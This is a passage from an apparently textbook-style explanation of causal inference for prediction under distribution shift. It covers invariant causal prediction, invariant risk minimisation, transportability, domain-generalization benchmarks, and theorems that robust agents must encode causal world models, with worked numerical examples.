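Jonnalagedda and colleagues give no cut-offs, because a threshold from one data set might not suit another. Good values also would not prove that untestable assumptions, such as faithfulness, hold.

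After running a program, the analyst should run it again on data in which the link between cause and effect has been broken. The score on this data depends on how the link is broken. Shuffling the labels in CauFin gave an average score of 0.50, but shifting the actions in time gave up to 0.56 because it preserved more of the differences between companies. The shift must also be long enough to move the real effects outside the period under study. Moving every action by one quarter left them inside it and still gave scores of 0.63 to 0.68.

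Any reported accuracy should be compared with simple baselines. On simulated data, these are sorting the variables by variance and by number of relatives. On real data with expert labels, they are pairwise correlation and a rule based on the labels alone. If a new method cannot beat these baselines, its score is not evidence that it has found causal structure.

Most analysts have no true graph to compare with, but they can use adjustment identification distance (AID) to compare the outputs of two programs. If the graphs differ in many edges but imply the same effects, the disagreement may not matter. The analyst can also count disagreements only for the effects of interest. This comparison measures only agreement, and two programs that share a false assumption may agree on a wrong answer.

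An analyst can also test the graph's missing arrows by taking each unconnected pair, holding a suitable set of parents fixed, and checking whether any dependence remains. At the 5% significance level, about one true independence in twenty will fail this test by chance. In CauFin, the failure rate for pairs labelled not direct was between 14% and 44%. That is far too high to be chance alone, so the expert graph is incomplete, the tests are not working properly, or both.

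This test cannot distinguish graphs in the same equivalence class, so where possible the analyst should hold out the results of an experiment and check whether the graph predicts them. One experiment may be enough to reject a graph. For example, the analyst could reject the grill graph with its last arrow reversed by turning up the flame and checking the meat.

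## Using causes to predict in changed conditions

In the hospital example, severity and treatment both influence recovery. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients, but its doctors treat 20% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild ones, the opposite of the first hospital's policy. The recovery rate is 0.82 among treated patients and 0.48 among untreated ones. A forecast based only on treatment, using the first hospital's rates, would predict 0.58 and 0.72. A forecast based on both severity and treatment would still be right, because a severe patient who gets the treatment recovers with probability 0.5 in either hospital.

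The second hospital's doctors changed the equation for treatment but not the one for recovery. In general, if the equation for an outcome Y stays the same, so does the distribution of Y given all its causes, however the other variables change. Researchers call this the invariance of mechanisms. It suggests that a causal predictor, which uses only the causes of Y as inputs, should keep working in new environments, such as other hospitals, years or countries.

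### What a non-cause adds and what it risks

Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, where X₁ has variance 1 and

Y = X₁ + e₁, X₂ = Y + e₂.

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.25. X₁ could be a person's exposure to a pollutant, Y the damage to their lungs, and X₂ the result of their breathing test.

The causal predictor estimates Y as X₁ and has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of e₁. Least squares with both inputs gives 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Substituting the equations shows that this estimate is off by 0.8e₂ − 0.2e₁, so its mean squared error is 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2. The breathing test is a better clue to lung damage than exposure is, even though it doesn't cause the damage.

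The next table keeps both predictors as they are and changes the system around them:

| Change after training | Error with X₁ only | Error with X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance of e₂ rises to 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Variance of e₂ rises to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ changes sign: X₂ = −Y + e₂ | 1 | 5.96 |
| Someone sets X₂ to 100 | 1 | about 6,400 |
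| Variance of e₁ rises to 4 | 4 | 0.32 |

The noise variance of the test has to grow sixfold before the analyst would do better without it. If the test changes sign, however, keeping it is much worse than always predicting the average of Y, which has an error of 2. In the last row, the equation for Y has changed, and the causal predictor's error grows more because X₂ still responds to the actual damage.

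The causal predictor is the best choice in the worst case. Among all predictors f, it minimises

max over P of E_P[(Y − f(X))²],

where P ranges over every distribution that interventions on the inputs can produce. In the example, any predictor that gives weight to X₂ can be made as wrong as we like by setting X₂ to a large enough number. The same is true of any linear predictor that uses X₁ with a slope other than 1. Only the causal predictor has a bounded error.

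In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) state two assumptions behind this guarantee. The inputs must include every cause of Y, and the new environment may differ only through interventions on the inputs. The forecast from treatment alone violated the first assumption because it omitted severity. The second can fail because mechanisms differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

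In practice, the analyst must also have learned the right function over the range of values in the new environment, which is difficult if the relation is curved and the training data cover only part of that range. The worst case must also be worth guarding against, because for shifts as mild as the one in the third row of the table, the causal predictor is the less accurate of the two even though the guarantee holds.

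### Invariant causal prediction

If predictions from the causes are stable, an analyst can look for causes by looking for stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed this idea into a method that needs data from at least two environments:

1. For each possible set of inputs, test whether Y has the same relation to those inputs in every environment.
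2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the variables that appear in all of them.

Suppose the first environment is the original chain. In the second, the variance of X₁ is 4 and that of e₂ is 1. These are the best linear predictors in each, with their errors in brackets:

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) |
| X₁ | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| X₂ | 0.89X₂ (0.22) | 0.83X₂ (0.83) |
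| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ (0.2) | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) |

Only X₁ passes, so the method returns X₁. With tests at the 5% level, its output includes a non-cause in at most 5% of samples. This is because the true set of causes passes in at least 95% of samples, and when it passes, any variable that appears in every passing set must be a true cause.

Because the method is this cautious, it often reports no causes. If X₁ had the same variance in both environments, Y would have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would pass too. The empty set contains no variables, so the method would report no causes.

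It also returns nothing when a hidden cause of Y shifts and no set of variables passes its test. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, applied the method to hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather variables as inputs. It found no causes in any of five rounds of testing, so it predicted the average. Its error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables.

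A further limit is the number of sets, which doubles with every added input and exceeds a million for 20 inputs.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching over sets of inputs makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes anything we want to predict. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network classifies the backgrounds and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable.

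Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, uses such differences to learn features. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

The constraint excludes features whose relation to the label varies, since no single classifier would be best for them everywhere. It is too hard to impose exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

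minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope is not zero in some environment, scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error there. Take the predictor 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ and two environments in which e₂ has variance 0.25 and 1. The slope is 0 in the first and 0.96 in the second, where smaller predictions would be better because X₂ is noisier. The causal predictor has a slope of 0 in both. Every linear predictor that gives weight to X₂ has a non-zero slope in at least one of the two environments, so with a large enough λ the method uses only X₁.

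Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an altered set of handwritten digits that *Fishr* (2021) describes in detail. Each image is labelled as a digit from 0 to 4 or from 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only colour is therefore right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while a model that identifies every digit perfectly by its shape is right on 75% of both.

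IRM can learn to ignore the colour, but whether it does is sensitive to the training settings. According to *Fishr*, the original experiment used a penalty weight of about 91,000, switched on after 190 training steps, and the developers had picked these values from 50 random trials. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original version worked only if the penalty was switched on after about 200 to 300 steps, but that adding a common normalisation technique made it much more reliable.

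In a later comparison on Colored MNIST, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that neither ordinary training nor the established alternatives got more than 10.5% of images right when the link between colour and label was reversed. The way researchers choose settings helps explain this. On held-out images from the training environments, a model that uses colour scores 85% and one that ignores it scores at most 75%, so choosing settings by that score selects the model that uses colour.

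### When IRM fails and when it works

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that IRM can fail even when it is well tuned. Their model's data mix invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, with environmental features, such as the background, whose relation to the label changes. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Images with a hundred environmental features would require 101 training environments, but most data sets have only a handful.

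When the mixture is nonlinear, a predictor can almost satisfy IRM's objective and match the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet still fail in new environments. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model from ordinary training, and its accuracy is close to zero when the environmental correlations reverse. This is possible because IRM constrains a predictor only where there are data, so a flexible network can satisfy the constraint there and make arbitrary predictions elsewhere.

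IRM does better when the environments clearly expose a single shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three collections of texts. In one version, they inserted a meaningless word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. On book reviews, test accuracy was 11.7% with ordinary training and 67.2% with IRM. Across nine combinations of text collection and shortcut, IRM's accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points higher than ordinary training's when the shortcut reversed, and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower when it held.

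They also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies, and again reversed it in the test. IRM raised accuracy from 43% to 79% on average over ten pairs of professions. These experiments fit the linear theorem because each has roughly one environmental feature and two environments, and they trained only the model's last layer, which is linear. When the two environments had the same correlation, IRM did no better than ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the environments were ready-made categories, such as genres of text, and IRM had little or no advantage.

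Some shortcuts carry real information. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, a strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 76% to 72%.

IRM also imposes only one kind of stability. Suppose lung damage becomes more common but the breathing test works as before. People with a given amount of damage still get the same distribution of results, but people with a given result are now more likely to have lung damage. IRM requires the distribution of damage at a given result to stay the same, so it would penalise a model that relied on the test alone. The method of Behnam and Wang, described earlier, is meant to avoid such mismatches.

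### Transportability

An analyst who knows the causal graph, and which of its mechanisms differ between two populations, may not need to search for relationships that stay stable across them. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability for this case. It gives rules for deciding whether results from one population, combined with the available data from another, are enough to determine a causal effect in the second.

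Suppose only 10% of patients at a third hospital are severe, and that the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients and in whom their doctors treat. The recovery rates for each group carry over, and only the weights in the adjustment formula change:

P*(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) P*(s),

where the star marks the third hospital. Treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, and treating no one 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the hospitals also differed in nursing, which affects recovery directly, the first hospital's rates would not carry over and the analyst would need outcome data from the third.

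### Sixteen tasks with real data

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four developers of IRM, released DomainBed, a suite of seven image data sets for testing predictors in new environments. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, notes that earlier work had no clear rule for choosing settings and may have used the test data to choose them. Under DomainBed's stricter procedure, no method, including IRM, consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

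DomainBed compared training methods. Nastl and Hardt instead compared sets of inputs, which tests the claim about causes more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments, and sorted the features using published research and medical advice. For example, one task was to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, and the environments were racial groups:

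| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | The causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | Also obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
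| Anti-causal | Almost certainly an effect of the target | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

They trained about 42,000 models, from boosted trees to recent neural networks, and chose the models' settings without using data from the new environment. Up to statistical error, models using all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the training environments and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using the causal features came last.

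Nastl and Hardt also found that using only causal features rarely made a model lose less accuracy in a new environment. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Effects of the target, called anti-causal features, were useful too. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them, even though on their own they were no better than a constant guess and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in the new environment.

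IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery programs rarely found any causes: invariant causal prediction did so in one of six tasks, PC in four of 14 and FCI in one of 14. PC listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which seems to reverse cause and effect.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets did better than the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where some subsets did better in the new environment. All of those subsets left out the skill the question tested, which is clearly a cause of the answer.

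The comparison with the strictest set has limited value because that set almost certainly omits causes, so the guarantee does not apply to it. It has four of the 25 features for diabetes and five of 7,491 for hospital deaths, and in seven tasks models trained on it often did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal set is a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with this set was indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so leaving out the non-causes brought no measurable gain in stability.

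### Whether the tests contained the right shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* with evidence from Nastl and Hardt's appendix. For three tasks where causal features did especially badly, they examined how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. Many of the largest changes were for features labelled causal, including place of birth and race when predicting income, and age when predicting public health coverage. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders, so Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory under the theory's assumptions.

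That explains the result but doesn't make causal selection more useful. Nastl and Hardt disputed only whether the theorem's assumptions hold in ordinary data, and according to the reply, they did not hold here. A shift in a single feature's relation to the target is also weak evidence that the feature was mislabeled, because stability is guaranteed only given all the causes together. In the hospital example, treatment is a cause of recovery, yet the recovery rate among treated patients rose from 0.58 to 0.82 when the doctors changed their policy.

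Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the relation between the non-causal features and the target either stays the same or reverses. As in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, the predictor that uses all the features predicts better when the relation stays the same, and the causal predictor does better when it reverses. Which one is more useful in practice depends on how often real shifts resemble the reversal.

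Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, found that a model can score higher on a benchmark by avoiding non-causal features only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become noisy enough in the new environment. In the chain, this means a change of sign or a noise variance above 1.5. With a noise variance of 1, the benchmark would include a real shift, but the model that uses X₂ would still score higher.

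Benchmarks that fail this condition often show "accuracy on the line": models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found this pattern in most of the leading data sets they checked. They conclude that ordinary training performs best on these benchmarks because relying on a shortcut never lowers accuracy under their shifts. *Spawrious* (2023) had made a similar point about DomainBed, where only Colored MNIST has a shortcut built in on purpose.

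Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of examples in widely used benchmarks on which otherwise better models did worse. Some of these groups covered more than half of the test set. They show that shortcuts can do harm in these data, but the program searched for examples with this pattern, so a new environment need not consist of such examples.

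This problem occurs in some real applications. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients in the images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube to identify the condition. It would miss untreated patients, the ones doctors most need to find.

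Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark without harmful shifts can't show that a method resists them. But selecting only benchmarks where shortcuts fail would guarantee the opposite result and not show how common such failures are. In a study of hospital data with artificial shifts, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the shortcut was extremely strong, and even then did poorly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that the web-collected training sets of large modern image models cover so many styles of image that a supposedly new test environment may already be in them.

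### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give another reason why non-causal features help. They attribute the success of ordinary training and of large feature sets to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In their simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope because environments with high values of X have low values of the confounder. IRM also gives a negative slope. Giving the model a summary of each environment, such as the mean and spread of X, makes the slope positive, and adding a variable that carries information about the confounder improves the predictions further.

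A later presentation of this work, *When Shifts Happen*, compares methods using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. These are the accuracies in new environments, in per cent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO, which targets the worst training environment | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
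| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx, which penalises unequal errors across environments | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Using all the features gives better results than using only the causal ones in all five rows. The arguably causal features do slightly better than the full set in three of them. Replacing IRM with XGBoost improves results more than any change of features within a row.

Zuo and Wang studied when a stand-in for a hidden cause is worth keeping. In their example, Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but only C₂ is on record. A third variable, X, depends on both:

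Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where both causes and both noise terms have variance 1. X doesn't influence Y, but it carries information about C₁. Least squares gives C₂ as the predictor without X and 1.5C₂ + 0.5X with it. If the analyst fits both before any shift, their errors afterwards are as follows:

| Change after training | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
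| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2 | 2.5 |

The predictor that uses only the recorded cause loses its guarantee when another cause is missing from the data. Its error triples in the second and third rows, even though the equation for Y has not changed. Dropping X helps only when X becomes unreliable, which in this example means extra noise with a variance above 2.

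Zuo and Wang's method learns from many training environments how to choose features based on summaries of the inputs, such as their spreads and correlations. To predict in a new environment, it needs the inputs but no outcomes. On the bike data its error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. A more flexible model that adjusted every coefficient to the day had an error of 30.4. On census data from US states, the method's gain over ordinary regression was tiny compared with the variation between groups of states. With one choice of summaries, the flexible model's error for Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summaries lay far outside the range of the training states.

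No method of this kind can always choose correctly. In the last two rows of the table, the extra noise changes the joint distribution of C₂ and X in exactly the same way, but X is worth keeping in only one of them. Telling the two cases apart requires some outcomes from the new environment or knowledge of what changed there.

Another option is to keep all the features but limit how much a model relies on suspicious patterns. A hidden confounder that affects many inputs makes them vary together. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) changes boosted trees so that they learn such shared patterns more slowly, and stops training before the trees have fully learned them. This helps only if the confounder affects many inputs, and it would also delay learning a real signal that the inputs share.

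### Before dropping a feature

A feature that does not cause the target can still be worth keeping. It is more useful to ask what could reverse or remove its relation to the target, and whether that could happen where the model will be used. The chest tube is a poor feature for a model meant to find new cases, because the model will be used on patients who have no tube yet. A laboratory test that every hospital runs on the same machine is much safer, even though its result is an effect of the disease. Features that reflect people's decisions, such as who receives a treatment, need particular care because a new policy can change them suddenly.

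The analyst should then list the known causes of the target that are missing from the data. If any are important, the feature may be a proxy for them, and the remaining features are not guaranteed to be stable either.

With data from several environments, the analyst can test the feature directly by leaving out one environment at a time, training with and without the feature, and comparing the errors in the environment left out. Errors in the worst environment and in groups of cases where a mistake would be serious deserve as much attention as the average error. If the feature's relation to the target barely varies across the available environments, the test gives little evidence about a larger shift. The analyst can simulate one by adding noise to the feature or reversing its relation to the target in the held-out data, and see how large the change must be before the model without the feature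 predicts better.

Redundancy alone is a weak reason to remove features. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, simulated 3,450 data sets with no shift between training and test. In each, they identified the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant, which consists of the target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Training on this set reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps some weight on every feature, but by only 4% for XGBoost. When they estimated the set with causal discovery, training on it rarely beat using every feature. In a linear model with 1,000 records, each redundant feature adds only about a thousandth of the noise variance to the error. More data reduces this added error, but not the error from leaving out a feature the model needs.

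If doubt remains, a small sample of outcomes from the new environment is more useful than further argument about the graph. With a few hundred labelled cases, the analyst can compare the two models where they will be used, and repeat the comparison whenever a policy or measuring instrument changes.

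## Whether an agent that adapts must hold a causal model

Anyone who knows a system's causal graph and probabilities can work out how to respond when part of the system changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that if an agent responds well to every change of a certain kind, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the graph.

Transportability theory also connects causal knowledge with new environments, but it starts from assumptions that an analyst can write down as a graph. The theorem shows that agents that meet its conditions need causal knowledge to cope with change, even if they rely on assumptions of other kinds, as a neural network may.

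### The theorem

An agent makes one decision, D, and receives a utility, U, which depends on D and on some variables in the environment. Each variable has finitely many values, and the list includes all common causes. The agent may observe some of the variables or none. Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions:

- The decision does not influence any variable that affects the utility. Labelling an image usually meets this condition, while driving a car does not.
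- No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables. Otherwise the agent could ignore all changes.

An agent's regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. For example, it could set the variable to a constant, add a constant to it, or swap 0 and 1. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with given probabilities. Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because they make sense whatever the causal graph is. An intervention that made Y depend on X, by contrast, would create a loop if Y already influenced X.

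The result has three parts:

1. In almost all such environments, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility, directly or through the agent's decision.
2. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack some weak arrows.
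3. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the optimal policy after any such shift and for any utility that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small regret.

As in the defence of faithfulness, "almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume. One exception occurs when a variable affects only the spread of a second variable and the agent's expected utility depends only on the second variable's mean.

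### Reading a model off an agent's guesses

Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden variable Y, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so it should guess 0. Now someone forces Y to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the agent the value of q. The probability that Y is 1 becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7q.

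This reaches one half at q = 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, where the best guess switches from 0 to 1. An observer who knows only the rules of the game and the agent's guesses can work backwards. If p is the original probability that Y is 1, then

p = (0.5 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.214/0.714 = 0.3.

Richens and Everitt define q the other way round, as the probability of leaving Y alone, so their formula gives a switching point of 0.714.

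The observer can then repeat the procedure while someone sets a second hidden variable, X:

| Setting of X | Probability that Y = 1 | Best guess switches at q = |
|---|---|---|
| X left alone | 0.3 | 0.286 |
| do(X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| do(X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.167 |

The switching points differ, so X influences Y. We can also work out from them how often X is 1, although nobody asked the agent about X. Without intervention, Y is 1 with probability 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4, so X must be 1 half the time.

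An arrow from Y to X could produce the same joint distribution. Setting X would then have no effect on Y, and the best guess would switch at q = 0.286 in every row. Suppose an agent in that world knew the joint distribution but believed the arrow ran from X to Y. If it were told that X was set to 1 and that q = 0.2, it would calculate a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 and guess 1. The true probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so that guess would be right 44% of the time, while guessing 0 would be right 56% of the time. Its mistake about the arrow therefore gives it a regret of 0.12.

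An agent with some regret can switch too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32, and the observer's estimate of p will be between 0.26 and 0.33. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles this range. With a regret of 0.05, the observer can still detect the influence of X in the table, but could miss the arrow if setting X only moved the probability from 0.28 to 0.32.

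Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which influenced the other. The agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method correctly identified which variable influenced the other in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated agents were optimal policies with errors added, so the experiment tested whether the method could extract a causal model, not whether a trained agent would acquire one.

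### Hidden causal discovery in prediction

The theorem also applies to ordinary prediction. Suppose a disease, Y, causes a symptom, X, and a program predicts the disease from the symptom. With enough records, the program can learn how often each combination of X and Y occurs, which is their joint distribution. To predict well after any known change to either variable, it must also know that Y causes X, and the joint distribution generally does not reveal this. Learning to handle such changes therefore requires causal discovery.

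Unlabelled data from the new environment can help. If the disease becomes more common, so does the symptom, but a change in the symptom alone would not affect how common the disease is.

The program in this example predicts a cause from its effect. So Nastl and Hardt's finding that models predict best when they use all features, including non-causes, does not contradict the theorem, which is about what an agent must know, not which inputs it should use.

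### Whether general intelligence needs a causal model

Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Richens and Everitt write that they have "resolved this conjecture" and that causal world models are necessary for robust and general AI. A world model is information about how an environment responds to actions, held inside an agent or recoverable from its behaviour. Their conclusion follows if "robust" means low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Most people require much less than this when they call an agent intelligent.

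For example, an agent that faced only changes to Y could guess perfectly by knowing the figure 0.3, without knowing that X exists. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. The theorem also does not cover an agent that handles nearly every shift well but badly misjudges one. People, the usual example of general intelligence, make such misjudgements.

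The theorem also assumes that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply that this only makes the task easier. An agent that can adapt without this information could also receive it and ignore it, so the harder task requires at least the knowledge that the easier one does.

This reply works for an agent that already has all the knowledge it needs when it enters a new environment, but less well for one that learns there. Suppose an agent knows nothing about X or Y, but in each new environment it tries both guesses many times and keeps the better one. Its final guesses would switch at the points in the table, so an observer could reconstruct the graph from them. But the agent had no causal model beforehand, because the information came from its trials. Richens and Everitt limit their claim about agents to those that adapt without retraining. For an agent that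 learns from data in new environments, the theorem implies only that its original data and the data from all the new environments together determine the model.

An agent can also start with a causal model and work out which shift has occurred. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the planner treats shifts as interventions on a causal model and keeps a joint belief about the current state and the environment it is in. This illustrates the converse, that causal knowledge helps an agent adapt.

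The theorem assumes that decisions leave the environment unchanged, which excludes most control problems, such as steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to these problems, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses this case, as its title indicates.

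### Recoverable and represented models

Richens and Everitt call an agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that each can be calculated from the other. This does not require any part of the agent to represent the graph. For example, an agent could be a long table that lists the best guess for each setting of X and each value of q, to three decimal places. An observer could work out the arrow from X to Y from where the entries change, but the agent only looks up entries, and no part of it represents the arrow or the number 0.3.

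To recover the model, an observer needs the list of variables, the utility function and the agent's choices under a great many shifts. The observer must then do a calculation that the agent itself may never perform.

To show that an agent represents something, researchers need evidence from its internal activity. They look for a pattern of activity in a network that encodes, say, a position in a board game, then change the pattern and check whether the network's moves change to match. Richens and Everitt cite such an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. A behavioural test can give a different result, because a lookup table would pass it without an internal model, and an agent with a good model might fail it by planning badly.

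The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that training an agent for reward across many environments gives it an incentive to learn one, since it cannot otherwise generalise to all of them. But they add that the agent cannot learn a model that its training data do not determine. The theorem is therefore useful in practice as an impossibility result. If the data do not determine the direction of an arrow in the causal graph, and the developer has no further assumption that does, no training method can guarantee low regret under every shift.

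### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent observes the state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

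A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3. Its goal is to push the door 20 times and get either at most r openings or more than r, and its first action must show which it is aiming for. The chance of at most five openings is 0.42, so for r = 5 the robot should choose "more than five". The chance of at most six is 0.61, so for r = 6 it should choose "at most six". An observer who sees the robot's choice switch between r = 5 and r = 6 can infer that each push opens the door with a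 probability between about 0.28 and 0.33.

For agents that do not randomise, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, this gives:

| Goal depth | Error bound, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent in the last column needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices on deep goals still give a fairly close estimate of the probability, because a bad choice on such a goal almost always fails. Even with 20 pushes, a robot that bet on more than 12 openings would succeed about once in 800 attempts, while the opposite bet would nearly always succeed.

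Rare transitions are less well determined, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing little about them. If P is 0.001, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

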